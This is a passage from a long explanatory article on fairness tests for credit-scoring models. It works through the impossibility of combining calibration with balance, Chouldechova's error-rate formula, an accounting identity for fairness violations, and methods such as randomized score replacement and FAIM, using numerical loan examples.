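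### Separating the cutoff from the mix of borrowers

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) combines the outcome test with a comparison of approval rates. The combined test indicates discrimination against a group only if the lender approves its members less often and its approved members repay more often. In the altered example, group A's borrowers repay more often (90% against 80%), but the lender also approves group A's applicants more often (75% against 25%), so the test correctly finds no evidence of a double standard.

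Gaebler and Goel prove that, under one main condition, the test is right whenever it finds discrimination. The condition is that a group's share of applicants either keeps rising or keeps falling as risk rises. Suppose group B's share keeps rising. With one cutoff for everyone, group B would then have both a lower approval rate and a higher default rate among its borrowers. Neither group could have both a lower approval rate and a lower default rate, so a group that has both must face a stricter cutoff.

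The condition can fail when a lender can tell good risks from bad more easily in one group than in the other. Gaebler and Goel give an example in which a lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 38% of one group, of whom 67% repay, and 50% of the other, of whom 62% repay. The combined test would wrongly report discrimination against the group with the lower approval rate. In data from an online lending platform, the condition held approximately when they compared Black or Hispanic applicants with white applicants. However, they had to estimate risk from incomplete information, which included repayment records only for approved loans.

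Simoiu and colleagues instead estimate the cutoffs directly. Their method uses a statistical model of how risk varies within each group, and Gaebler and Goel warn that the results are sensitive to the form of that model. When Simoiu and colleagues applied the method to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice as well as in theory.

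Researchers can also try to measure defaults among borrowers who only just qualified. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of consumer credit, estimates that these marginal borrowers default 1 to 6 percentage points more often than the average borrower in the same group. It finds no statistically significant difference between the groups' marginal default rates, so this more exact version of Becker's test gave no evidence of bias in the bank's approvals. An ordinary outcome test compares the groups' average default rates, which can differ even when the marginal rates are the same.

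Researchers developed these methods for decisions based on a standard nobody could observe, such as a loan officer's judgment or a police officer's suspicion. A lender that uses a score and a fixed cutoff can show an auditor the cutoff, so comparing averages among accepted applicants is little use for checking whether the standard is the same for everyone. It is more useful to check whether the scores are equally accurate for each group.

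### What it takes to make the averages equal

A lender could require predictive parity and change its decisions until the default rates match. In the altered example, where group B's applicants all score 0.2 or 0.5, the default rate among group B's borrowers cannot fall below 20%. To match that rate in group A, the lender would have to approve one applicant who scores 0.5 for every three who score 0.1, while still refusing everyone in group B who scores 0.5.

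Approving everyone in group A to match the default rates would also cut the lender's expected earnings from 17,500 under the single cutoff to 12,500, assuming a gain of 30 on each repaid loan and a loss of 70 on each default. If the lender stopped lending to group B, it would earn 15,000 and have no second default rate to compare. A rule based only on default rates among approved loans would therefore give it a reason to stop lending to group B.

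Baumann and colleagues studied the most profitable lending policies under such rules. If only the default rate among approved applicants must be equal across groups, the best policy is a separate cutoff for each group. In some populations, however, one group's cutoff is reversed, so the lender approves its riskiest members and refuses its safest. If the default rate among refused applicants must also be equal, a cutoff is not enough in every group except one, and the lender has to refuse some people while approving others in the same group who are more likely to default.

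Baumann and colleagues assume that scores vary continuously. Benger and Ligett's method, published in February 2026, finds the best decisions when calibrated scores take a limited number of values, as in most real systems. For each group, it works out every pair of default rates the lender could achieve, one among approved applicants and the other among refused applicants. At any given approval rate, a cutoff separates good risks from bad as well as possible, if necessary with a lottery among applicants whose score is exactly at the cutoff. Using a lottery for some other applicants too makes the separation worse and moves both default rates towards the group's base rate. The method then finds the pairs achievable in both groups and picks the one with the lowest cost of errors.

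The best pair is usually at the limit of what is possible in one group but not in the other. In the second group, the lender has to sort applicants less well than it could, for example by applying a cutoff to some applicants and deciding the rest by lottery.

Benger and Ligett tried the method on published statistics about FICO credit scores and defaults among white and Black consumers. They treated both kinds of error as equally costly, so the ordinary rule approves anyone with less than a 50% chance of default. Translated into default rates, the results are:

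| | Approved white applicants who default | Approved Black applicants who default | Refused white applicants who would default | Refused Black applicants who would default | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cutoff for both groups | 9% | 21% | 80% | 87% | 88.2% |
| Equal default rates | 9% | 9% | 77% | 77% | 86.8% |

The row for the shared cutoff is an example of infra-marginality in real data. Approved Black borrowers default more than twice as often as approved white borrowers, although the lender applies the same cutoff to both.

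Equalizing the rates lowers accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, but it makes credit harder for Black applicants to get. They face a stricter cutoff, and the share of refused Black applicants who would have repaid rises from 13% to 23%. For white applicants, no cutoff can produce the required pair of rates, so the lender would need something like a lottery. The exact figures depend on the assumption that both errors cost the same, which is unrealistic for a lender.

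The method also faces a legal obstacle because it uses each applicant's race to make the decision. Schmidt and Stephens note that US law prohibits lenders from considering race when they grant or deny credit.

### Testing without repayment records

A lender needs no repayment data to compare the average scores of accepted and rejected applicants, so it can run the comparison on the first day it uses a new model. It can also include all rejected applicants, whose missing repayment records are a serious problem for any test of balance.

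The drawback is that the comparison assumes the scores are accurate. If a model overstates women's risk, the average score of accepted women will also be too high. Coots and colleagues found an error of this kind when they rebuilt a lender's risk model. Benger and Ligett show how large a difference such errors can hide. If every score is within 2 percentage points of the true default rate, two groups with equal accepted averages can have default rates up to 4 points apart. A lender can check the scores of approved applicants once their loans have run for long enough, but not the scores of people it refused.

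Equal averages can also hide discrimination when every score is calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants and scores everyone by postal district, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of the same district default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The bank can then refuse nearly all Black applicants because they live in high-risk districts, even though many would qualify on their own records.

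Such a bank could have produced the scores of groups A and B, with 0.1 and 0.5 as the default rates of two districts. The average scores of accepted applicants would match across the groups, as would those of rejected applicants, so comparing them would reveal no problem. A test of balance would reveal a gap between the average scores of the two groups' repayers, but the gap would be the same if 0.1 and 0.5 were the best possible predictions.

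## Why balance conflicts with calibration

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can satisfy calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class together only if the groups have the same base rate or the data predict every applicant's outcome with certainty. Groups A and B have different base rates, so without perfect prediction, no model could give them equal average scores among both repayers and defaulters while keeping its scores calibrated.

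The theorem applies however the lender produces its scores, whether they come from a loan officer or a computer model, and even if they take the applicant's group into account. The proof assumes that the lender knows the true default rate for every combination of facts on an application, so better statistics on the same facts would not resolve the conflict.

### The proof

A group's calibrated scores average to its base rate, so they add up to its number of defaulters, which is 200 in group A and 400 in group B.

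A perfect model would give each defaulter a score of 1 and each repayer a score of 0. A real model gives many defaulters less than 1, and the repayers' scores must make up the shortfall. In group A, the defaulters' scores add up to 70, so the 800 repayers' scores must add up to the other 130. In group B, the defaulters' scores add up to 190, which leaves 210 for only 600 repayers.

Suppose the lender wanted defaulters to average 0.4 in both groups. Group A's 200 defaulters would then account for 80 of the group's total score of 200, leaving 120 for its 800 repayers, an average of 0.15. Group B's 400 defaulters would account for 160 of its total of 400, leaving 240 for its 600 repayers, an average of 0.4. Because Group B has more defaulters, it has more of the score left over and fewer repayers to spread it over.

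In general, let *μ* be a group's base rate, *y* the average score of its defaulters and *x* the average score of its repayers. Calibration makes the group's overall average equal to *μ*:

*μy* + (1 − *μ*)*x* = *μ*, so *x* = [*μ*/(1 − *μ*)] × (1 − *y*).

The fraction *μ*/(1 − *μ*) is the odds of default, 0.25 in group A and 0.667 in group B. If the score is balanced, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, so 0.25 × (1 − *y*) must equal 0.667 × (1 − *y*). This requires *y* = 1, which makes *x* = 0. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every defaulter must score exactly 1 and every repayer exactly 0. If the base rates were equal, the odds would match, and any value of *y* would satisfy the equation.

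The same algebra shows how much miscalibration balance requires. If both balance conditions hold, the groups' overall average scores differ by (*y* − *x*) times the difference in base rates, but calibration requires them to differ by as much as the base rates do. Groups E and F from the previous section had balanced scores, averaging 0.44 for defaulters and 0.2 for repayers. Their base rates of 20% and 40% differ by 20 points, but their average scores of 0.248 and 0.296 differ by only 0.24 × 20 = 4.8 points. The scores therefore overstate group E's risk and understate group F's.

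### Two lines that meet at one point

The proof can also be drawn as a graph, with the defaulters' average *y* on the horizontal axis and the repayers' average *x* on the vertical axis. Every calibrated score for group A lies on the straight line from (0.2, 0.2) to (1, 0). At the upper end, the lender cannot tell applicants apart and scores everyone at the base rate. Better models are further down the line, and a perfect one is at the bottom.

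Group B's line is steeper, running from (0.4, 0.4) to the same point (1, 0). Balance requires both groups to share a point on the graph, and the lines meet only at (1, 0). The lender's model puts group A at (0.35, 0.1625) and group B at (0.475, 0.35). Pleiss and colleagues draw the same graph with generalized error rates, using 1 − *y* instead of *y*, so their lines meet at zero.

How far down its line a group lies depends on how widely its scores vary. A person with score *s* defaults with probability *s*, so the defaulters' average is E[*S*²]/*μ* and the repayers' average is (*μ* − E[*S*²])/(1 − *μ*). Subtracting one from the other gives

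*y* − *x* = Var(*S*) / [*μ*(1 − *μ*)].

The denominator is the variance of the outcome itself, so *y* − *x* is the fraction of the variation in outcomes that the scores capture. The variance of the scores is 0.03 in both groups. Dividing by 0.16 gives 0.1875 for group A, and dividing by 0.24 gives 0.125 for group B. (These figures match the gaps between the two groups' repayers and between their defaulters only because group A's defaulters and group B's repayers both happen to average 0.35.)

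### When base rates are equal

Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions but do not guarantee it. Suppose groups H and J each have 1,000 applicants and a base rate of 30%. The lender has no useful information about individual applicants in group H, so they all score 0.3. In group J, half the applicants score 0.1 and half score 0.5. The scores are calibrated in both groups. Defaulters and repayers both average 0.3 in group H, but in group J defaulters average 0.433 and repayers 0.243. On the graph, the two groups are at different points on the same line.

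The lender could restore balance by giving everyone in group J a score of 0.3 too, but it would have to ignore everything it knows about them. Kleinberg and colleagues show when a less wasteful solution exists. The lender needs one informative calibrated score that separates defaulters from repayers at least as well in the first group as in the second, and another that does so at least as well in the second as in the first. It can then apply each score to a random share of applicants, in proportions that make the averages equal. This is impossible for groups H and J because every informative score separates defaulters from repayers better in group J.

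Even when a score can be both calibrated and balanced, it is less accurate than the best calibrated score, unless that best score is already balanced. If applicants with identical records must also receive identical scores, deciding whether an informative score of this kind exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Which conditions can hold together

A score can satisfy both balance conditions if the lender gives up calibration within groups, as with groups E and F. Kleinberg and colleagues left open when calibration can be combined with just one balance condition. A year later, Pleiss and colleagues showed that it can, but only if the model predicts well enough in the group where it makes larger errors.

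On the graph, balance for the positive class requires the two groups to have the same horizontal position, and balance for the negative class requires the same vertical position. Group B's line begins at *y* = 0.4, so calibrated scores can't give its defaulters an average below 0.4. Group A's defaulters average 0.35. If 0.1 and 0.5 are the best predictions available, the lender therefore can't match the defaulters' averages, even by making group B's scores less informative. It can't match the repayers' averages either, because group B's repayers average 0.35 and calibrated scores can't give group A's repayers an average above 0.2.

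Pleiss and colleagues found this problem with COMPAS. For white defendants who did not reoffend to have the same average score as Black defendants who did not reoffend, white defendants' calibrated scores would have had to be less informative than giving them all the same score.

Meeting one balance condition can widen the gap between the groups on the other. Suppose new data raised the average score of group A's defaulters to 0.475, the same as in group B. The average for group A's repayers would then fall to 0.131, and the gap between the groups' repayers would grow from 0.1875 to 0.219.

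In a loan book with few defaults, the lender's choice of which condition to meet matters a great deal. Suppose two groups have calibrated scores and base rates of 4% and 8%. If defaulters average 0.2 in both groups, repayers average 0.033 in the first and 0.070 in the second, a gap of less than 0.04, though the second average is about twice the first. If repayers instead average 0.035 in both, defaulters average 0.16 in the first and 0.60 in the second, a gap of 0.44.

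A lender might prefer to equalize a weighted sum of the two generalized error rates across groups, for instance by counting a false approval as three times as bad as a false rejection. Pleiss and colleagues prove that a calibrated score can also equalize one such sum. Equalizing two different sums while keeping the score calibrated again requires equal base rates or perfect prediction.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

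A natural reply to the theorem is that a small tolerance might remove the conflict. Suppose each of the three conditions may be off by a fraction *ε*. Kleinberg and colleagues define

*f*(*ε*) = √*ε* × max(1, 3√*ε* + 3/4)

and prove that either the base rates differ by no more than *f*(*ε*) or defaulters average at least 1 − *f*(*ε*) in both groups.

| Tolerance *ε* | *f*(*ε*) | Largest difference in base rates without near-perfect prediction |
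|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.032 | 3.2 points |
| 1% | 0.105 | 10.5 points |
| 5% | 0.318 | 31.8 points |

The base rates of groups A and B differ by 20 points. With a tolerance of 1%, their defaulters would need average scores of at least 0.895, far above the actual 0.35 and 0.475. With a tolerance of 5%, the formula no longer rules anything out for these groups.

A tolerance of 5% may still not be enough. The general formula has to cover every possible case, so it is loose in most of them. If groups A and B keep exactly calibrated scores and each pair of averages may differ by up to 5%, the equation for the two lines still requires group A's defaulters to have an average score of at least 0.92. For a particular loan book, the equation is a better guide than the general formula.

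Balance and calibration are easier to reconcile if the tolerance is wider or the base rates are closer together. In *The possibility of fairness* (2023), Bell and colleagues found empirically that allowing small violations can make it feasible to satisfy several fairness conditions at once, more so when the model predicts well.

### Chouldechova's theorem for yes-or-no decisions

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved a parallel result for decisions instead of average scores at about the same time. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) starts from predictive parity among people labelled high risk. In lending, this means the same share of refused applicants in each group would have defaulted.

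Let *d* be that share, FA the false approval rate and FR the false rejection rate. Refused defaulters make up a fraction *μ*(1 − FA) of the group's applicants, and refused repayers a fraction (1 − *μ*)FR. Among refused applicants, the ratio of repayers to defaulters is (1 − *d*)/*d*. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal gives Chouldechova's formula:

FR = [*μ*/(1 − *μ*)] × [(1 − *d*)/*d*] × (1 − FA).

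If *d* and FA are the same in both groups, the false rejection rate must be higher in the group with the higher odds of default. In the main example, half of the refused applicants in each group would have defaulted, so (1 − *d*)/*d* = 1. The formula gives false rejection rates of 0.25 × 0.625 = 15.6% for group A and 0.667 × 0.9375 = 62.5% for group B, matching those found earlier.

The COMPAS figures fit the same pattern. The first version of Chouldechova's paper (2016) gives reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, which predate Barenstein's correction of the data. With these rates and ProPublica's error rates, the formula implies that 62% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants labelled higher risk reoffended, which is close to predictive parity. If the two groups had had equal shares and equal false negative rates, the false positive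 rate would still have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was about two, so the difference in base rates does not by itself determine the size of the gap ProPublica found.

Chouldechova also calculated how such gaps affect people when a high-risk label brings a heavier penalty. Among those who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between groups equals the difference between the heavy and light penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. The same calculation applies to interest rates and explains the 3.75-percentage-point gap between the two groups' repayers in the earlier pricing example.

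### Refusing only certain defaulters

Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, explain why these quantities constrain one another. A lender's decisions divide a group into four parts: approved repayers, refused repayers, approved defaulters and refused defaulters. Because the four shares add up to one, three independent figures determine them all. The base rate, the default rate among refused applicants and the false approval rate therefore determine the false rejection rate.

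They also point out an exception, in which the lender can identify half of the defaulters in each group with certainty and refuses only them. Everyone it refuses would have defaulted, so *d* = 1 and the false rejection rate is zero in both groups. The false approval rate is 50% in both. Predictive parity among refused applicants and equalized odds then both hold, although base rates differ and the lender misses half of the defaulters.

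Default rates still differ among *approved* applicants, at 11% in group A (100 of 900) and 25% in group B (200 of 800). A proof in *CS 294*, a set of course notes on fairness in machine learning, rules out this case by requiring predictive parity among approved applicants as well as refused ones.

### Error rates under a calibrated score

Chouldechova's theorem assumes predictive parity at the cutoff, which calibration does not guarantee, as the problems with the outcome test showed. She stated in the 2016 version that calibration does guarantee it, but corrected this in the 2017 version. Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithmic Fairness (Lecture 15)* (2021) describes calibration as "almost" implying predictive parity, since the guarantee holds if the scores above the cutoff have the same distribution in both groups.

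Reich and Vijaykumar proved that a lender with calibrated scores can sometimes find a cutoff at which the error rates match. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, shows that this is impossible under a common pattern in the data, in which one group's share of applicants keeps rising as the score rises. Gaebler and Goel's test of discrimination relies on the same pattern. If calibrated scores follow it and base rates differ, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false rejection rate and a lower false approval rate at every cutoff that refuses some applicants and approves others. The scores that Reich and Vijaykumar describe must therefore break the pattern somewhere.

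Camp also proves a minimum size for the gaps. At any such cutoff, either group A's false approval rate is at least twice group B's, where two is the ratio of their base rates, or group B's false rejection rate is at least 1.33 times group A's, where 1.33 is the ratio of their repayment rates. At the lender's cutoff of 0.3, the ratios are 6 and 4, so both exceed their minimums.

Camp confirmed that COMPAS scores follow the pattern for Black and white defendants. The pattern also held approximately on the lending platform that Gaebler and Goel studied. On a platform like that, if the scores are calibrated, applicants who would repay can expect to be refused more often in the group with more defaults than in the other group, whatever common cutoff the lender sets.

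### The accounting identity

The theorems say which combinations of conditions are impossible, but a lender whose scores fail some of them also needs to know how the failures are related. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, connect them in one equation. They assume that the score is calibrated overall, meaning that among all applicants with score *s*, a share *s* default, though the share may differ between groups. For such a score:

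weighted gap among defaulters + weighted gap among repayers + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share.

Every gap is group B's figure minus group A's. The gaps among defaulters and repayers are differences in average scores. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' default rates among people with the same score, added up over all scores. Elzayn and Goldin weight each gap by the fraction of all applicants it concerns times *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is group B's share of those applicants. A gap therefore gets the most weight when it concerns many people and both groups are well represented among them.

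| | Gap | Fraction of all applicants | *p*(1 − *p*) | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 0.125 | 0.3 | 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.2222 | 0.0083 |
| Repayers | 0.1875 | 0.7 | 3/7 × 4/7 = 0.2449 | 0.0321 |
| People with the same score | 0 | 1 | – | 0 |

The weighted gaps add up to 0.0405 before rounding, and about four fifths of that comes from repayers.

The other side of the equation includes the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between a person's score and outcome, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0. For a calibrated score, it is *s*(1 − *s*) among people with score *s*, so it is 0.09 for the 1,000 applicants who score 0.1 and 0.25 for the 1,000 who score 0.5, or 0.17 overall. Group B makes up 66.67% of defaulters and 42.86% of repayers, a difference of 0.2381. Multiplying the mean squared error by this difference gives 0.17 × 0.2381 = 0.0405, so the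 two sides are equal.

The proof splits up the covariance between default and membership of group B, which is 0.05 in the example. Across both groups, defaulters have an average score of 0.433 and repayers 0.243. The difference, 0.19, is the fraction of the variation in who defaults that the scores capture. The remaining 81% of the covariance, 0.0405, must appear either as a difference in scores between people with the same outcome, which is imbalance, or as a difference in outcomes between people with the same score, which is miscalibration.

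Elzayn and Goldin call this remainder the "total unfairness budget". Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows from the identity. If both balance conditions and calibration within groups hold, the left side is zero. Then either the mean squared error is zero or each group makes up the same share of defaulters as of repayers, which means that base rates are equal.

### Accuracy and the size of the budget

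Four ways of scoring groups A and B show how the budget can be divided:

| Score | Mean squared error | Defaulters | Repayers | Miscalibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.5, as in the example | 0.17 | 0.0083 | 0.0321 | 0 | 0.0405 |
| The group's base rate for everyone in it | 0.20 | 0.0133 | 0.0343 | 0 | 0.0476 |
| 0.3 for everyone in both groups | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Perfect prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

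Giving everyone a score of 0.3 satisfies both balance conditions, but people with that score default 20% of the time in group A and 40% in group B. The score is also less accurate than the original, so the total violation is larger. With the same applicants, changes to the score that don't affect accuracy can only shift the total from one kind of violation to another, while changes that reduce accuracy increase the total. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are "complements" in predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

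This conclusion is about the net total, in which opposite violations cancel. Groups H and J have equal base rates, so their budget is zero, yet their scores fail both balance conditions. Defaulters in group J score 0.133 higher on average than those in group H, and repayers score 0.057 lower. After weighting, these gaps are +0.01 and −0.01. If the lender had at first given everyone in both groups a score of 0.3, both balance conditions would have held. Learning more about group J made the scores more accurate and created both gaps, while the budget stayed at zero. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge the cancellation and say that it doesn't imply ethical approval. They suggest that a regulator worried about the largest gap could limit it directly.

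The total also depends on how many people belong to each group. If group A had 100,000 applicants instead of 1,000, with the same mix of scores, the gaps between the groups would still be 0.125 and 0.1875, but the budget would fall from 0.0405 to 0.0016 because group B would be a tiny share of the applicants. A small budget may therefore reflect a small minority rather than fair scores, so comparing totals between lenders could be misleading.

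The identity also fails without overall calibration. If the lender gave everyone a score of 0, the mean squared error would be 0.3 and the right side of the equation would be 0.0714, but the left side would still be 0.05. Elzayn and Goldin warn that a model calibrated on past data may not stay calibrated when the population changes.

### Tests on four data sets

Elzayn and Goldin tried the identity on four public data sets:

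| Data set | Outcome predicted | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | Black and white defendants |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Women and men |
| German Credit | Credit risk | People aged 25 to 60 and everyone else |
| Bank Marketing | Opening an account at a Portuguese bank | People over 25 and everyone else |

For each data set, they trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to gradient boosting, leaving out the variable that defined the groups. They began with one piece of information about each person and added more until the models had everything else available. After each step, they adjusted the scores to be calibrated overall, sorted people by score into 20 equal-sized bins, and measured the violations.

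In all four data sets, the measured total of imbalance and miscalibration stayed close to mean squared error times the difference in group share, and it shrank towards zero as the models became more accurate. Since the identity is a mathematical fact, this mainly shows that the overall calibration was good enough and that 20 bins were sufficient to measure the violations. The split between imbalance and miscalibration was less regular. It shifted as the models gained information, and some violations changed direction.

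Elzayn and Goldin also tested nine ready-made methods for making models fairer, five from the software package FairLearn and four from AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced either imbalance or miscalibration tended to increase the other. They also tended to make the models less accurate, which increased the total. Elzayn and Goldin then added a penalty for imbalance to a logistic regression. As they gradually increased the penalty, imbalance fell, but miscalibration and the total rose.

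When the penalty applied only to the gap in the positive class, the gap in the negative class also shrank in some data sets, but in the COMPAS data it moved so far that it reversed direction. A lender that corrects the scores of defaulters would therefore have to check how the scores of repayers change. Only one of the four data sets concerns loans, so the experiments provide little evidence of how often such a reversal would happen in lending.

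### Outcomes between repayment and default

The theorems treat every loan as either repaid or defaulted. Lenders may also want to predict an amount, such as the fraction of a loan they will lose. Elzayn and Goldin show that calibration and balance can be compatible in that case, even if the groups differ and prediction is imperfect.

The example can be put in terms of losses. Suppose losses are spread evenly between 0 and 100% of the loan, and the lender can predict only whether a loss will be above or below half. It predicts a loss of 75% for loans in the upper half and 25% for those in the lower half. One group accounts for 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half the size of the loss does not depend on group. Average losses then match the predictions in both groups, so calibration holds. Balance also holds, because people with the same actual loss receive the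 same prediction whatever their group. Yet expected losses are 70% in one group and 30% in the other.

The example works because the prediction jumps from 25% to 75% at the halfway point. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns if one group's share steadily rises or steadily falls as losses grow, and if the average prediction never changes by more than the actual loss does. The second condition rules out sudden jumps. Whether a model meets it depends partly on how strongly its training pulls predictions towards the average.

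## Changing scores or cutoffs to reduce the gaps

A lender whose model fails a test of balance can change either the scores or the cutoffs. Calibration and the two balance conditions conflict, so no method can satisfy all three. Some of the methods below aim to equalize average scores, and others only error rates.

### Replacing scores at random

Pleiss and colleagues devised a way to meet one balance condition while keeping scores calibrated. The lender starts with calibrated scores for two groups, then makes one group's scores less informative by replacing the scores of a random share of its applicants with the group's base rate. Because these applicants are chosen at random, they default at the base rate on average, so the new scores are still calibrated.

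To give repayers the same average score in both groups, the lender raises the lower average to match the higher one. It can raise that average only as far as the group's base rate, by giving everyone in the group the base rate as their score. The method therefore works only if the higher average is no greater than that base rate. For defaulters, the lender lowers the higher average instead, so the lower average must be at least as high as the other group's base rate.

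Groups A and B fail both requirements, as the previous section showed. The share of a group's scores that the lender would have to replace is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the gap between that group's average and its base rate. For repayers, this is (0.35 − 0.1625)/(0.2 − 0.1625) = 5, so the lender would have to replace five times as many scores as group A has. For defaulters, it would have to replace 1.67 times as many as group B has.

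The method does work if group A is paired with a more similar group, K, in which 700 applicants score 0.1 and 300 score 0.5. Group K's base rate is 22%, and its repayers have an average score of 0.177. To match this average in group A, the lender has to replace about 38% of the group's scores with 0.2, a share given by (0.177 − 0.1625)/(0.2 − 0.1625). This changes the scores of about 288 applicants who scored 0.1 and 96 who scored 0.5.

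| | Group K | Group A before | Group A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers' average score | 0.177 | 0.1625 | 0.177 |
| Defaulters' average score | 0.373 | 0.35 | 0.292 |
| False rejection rate at a cutoff of 0.3 | 19.2% | 15.6% | 9.6% |
| False approval rate at a cutoff of 0.3 | 31.8% | 37.5% | 61.5% |

The two groups' repayers now have the same average score, but the gap between their defaulters' average scores has grown from 0.023 to 0.080. The lender also now approves the 96 applicants whose scores fell from 0.5 to 0.2, so group A's false rejection rate drops further below group K's. If the lender gains 30 on each repaid loan and loses 70 on each default, its expected earnings from group A fall from 15,000 to about 13,100. If it sets interest rates by score, the 288 safer applicants pay higher rates than before because of a random draw.

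The group that loses information depends on which balance condition the lender meets. To equalize the defaulters' average scores instead, the lender would replace about 15% of group K's scores and leave group A's unchanged.

Pleiss and colleagues tested the method on three data sets, none of them about credit. In census data on income, they could equalize one kind of error between women and men, but the gap in the other kind grew. In medical data on 906 adults, they equalized a weighted sum of the errors between middle-aged people and seniors, counting a missed heart condition as three times as bad as a false alarm. The two groups' sums were already nearly equal, so the method changed little. This was the only test in which they considered the method viable. In the third test, on COMPAS, it failed for the same reason as with groups A and B.

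They object to their own method on two grounds, that it achieves equality only by making predictions worse for one group and that it treats people within that group differently at random. Another method might treat people within the group more evenly, but they prove that no calibrated scores can meet the condition with fewer errors if the original scores were the best available. They suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates, and to collect better data on the group with the larger errors.

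The method is nevertheless available in AI Fairness 360, a free software package. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on ways to reduce bias, says that version does not guarantee fairness and sacrifices performance for one group.

### Choosing a compromise between the three conditions

*Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called FAIM that partly meets all three conditions instead of fully meeting one or two. The lender decides how much weight to give calibration and each kind of balance.

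The method uses past applicants' scores, outcomes and groups to work out three new versions of each group's scores. In the calibrated version, each person's new score is the default rate among past applicants in their group who had the same old score. In the second version, repayers' scores have the same distribution in every group, and in the third, defaulters' scores do. Matching distributions is a stricter aim than balance, which requires only equal average scores.

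FAIM matches distributions using *optimal transport*, the mathematics behind the Wasserstein distance described earlier, which in effect pairs people by rank. Suppose 90% of repayers score below 0.2 in one group and below 0.4 in another. If the groups are the same size, repayers at that rank in both groups move to 0.3. FAIM then uses optimal transport again to combine each group's three versions into one compromise distribution, using the lender's weights. This produces a table for each group that converts a new applicant's old score into a new one.

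Zehlike and colleagues tried this on 100,000 invented loan applicants, half men and half women. They built the original model to score men too high and women too low, so it refused nearly every woman who would have repaid. The table compares the original decisions with two uses of FAIM. "Balance only" puts all the weight on balance for defaulters in the first two rows and on balance for repayers in the last two.

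| | Original | Balance only | Equal weights on all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulting men approved | 86.9% | 39.2% | 56.0% |
| Defaulting women approved | 0.0% | 1.6% | 5.7% |
| Repaying men refused | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Repaying women refused | 99.0% | 38.9% | 45.0% |

The gaps shrank but remained very large. The lender approved 39.2% of defaulting men and 1.6% of defaulting women. These shares would have been equal at any cutoff if defaulters' scores had the same distribution in both groups. One likely reason the gaps remained is that the lender cannot know which new applicants will default, so the conversion table has to shift the scores of repayers and defaulters together.

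Accuracy rose from 85.2% to 88.3% with equal weights. But the original scores were so badly calibrated that almost any correction would have helped, so this test provides little evidence about how much accuracy a lender with a good model would lose by using FAIM.

When Zehlike and colleagues compared men with women in the COMPAS data, FAIM changed the risk label only for people with a score of 5, at the cutoff. They concluded that the original predictions were too poor to be worth correcting. In a third test, on 62,461 products from the online shop Zalando, the original ranking missed 98.8% of the relevant products from little-known brands and 76.2% of those from well-known brands. With equal weights, these shares fell to 87.6% and 70.6%.

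For credit, Zehlike and colleagues suggest choosing the weights according to whether a wrongful refusal or a default would do more harm. A wrongful refusal may do more harm if the loan is small or well secured, and their example weights for this case are 0.5 on calibration, 0.35 on balance for repayers and 0.15 on balance for defaulters. For a large loan with little collateral, they would put more weight on balance for defaulters than on balance for repayers. They did not test these weights on loans.

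Zehlike and colleagues also say FAIM is unsuitable when scores can take only three or four possible values, so it can't be used in the two-score example. They cannot rule out that a mixture of weights makes all three conditions worse, although this did not happen in their tests.

### Calibrated scores with equal errors at one cutoff

Reich and Vijaykumar require equalized odds only of the lender's decisions at its chosen cutoff, so they first work out which decisions are compatible with calibrated scores. If the cutoff is *c*, the default rate in each group must be no higher than *c* among approved applicants and above *c* among refused applicants. These conditions are also sufficient, because the lender can give all the approved applicants in a group one score, equal to their default rate, and do the same for the refused applicants. Both scores are calibrated and lie on the correct sides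 of the cutoff.

Now suppose both groups have the same false rejection rate, FR, and the same false approval rate, FA. The condition on approved applicants is hardest to meet in the group with more defaults, and the condition on refused applicants is hardest to meet in the group with fewer. If the odds of default in these groups are *o*₁ and *o*₂ respectively, the conditions become

*o*₁ × FA/(1 − FR) ≤ *c*/(1 − *c*) and *o*₂ × (1 − FA)/FR > *c*/(1 − *c*).

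These conditions are easy to meet if both groups' base rates are below the cutoff, because approving everyone would meet them. The lender then only has to look for a more profitable solution. When the cutoff lies between the two base rates, the data must predict default well enough in both groups.

For groups A and B, the cutoff of 0.3 lies between the base rates of 20% and 40%. Both conditions hold with equality when the false rejection rate (FR) is 33.3% and the false approval rate (FA) is 42.9%, and each group's data must allow the lender to do better than these rates. Group A's data allow this, but in group B the lowest possible FA is 50% when FR is 33.3%, so no calibrated scores can produce equal error rates at this cutoff.

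The lender can equalize both error rates for groups A and K by changing only a few decisions. It refuses about 20 randomly chosen applicants in group A who scored 0.1 and approves about 21 in group K who scored 0.5. Both groups then have a false rejection rate of 17.9% and a false approval rate of 36.5%, and expected earnings from the two groups fall by about 3%. The lender can give approved applicants a score of 0.10 in group A and 0.11 in group K, and refused applicants a score of 0.47 in group A and 0.50 in group K. These scores are still unbalanced, with repayers averaging 0.166 in group A and 0.181 in group K.

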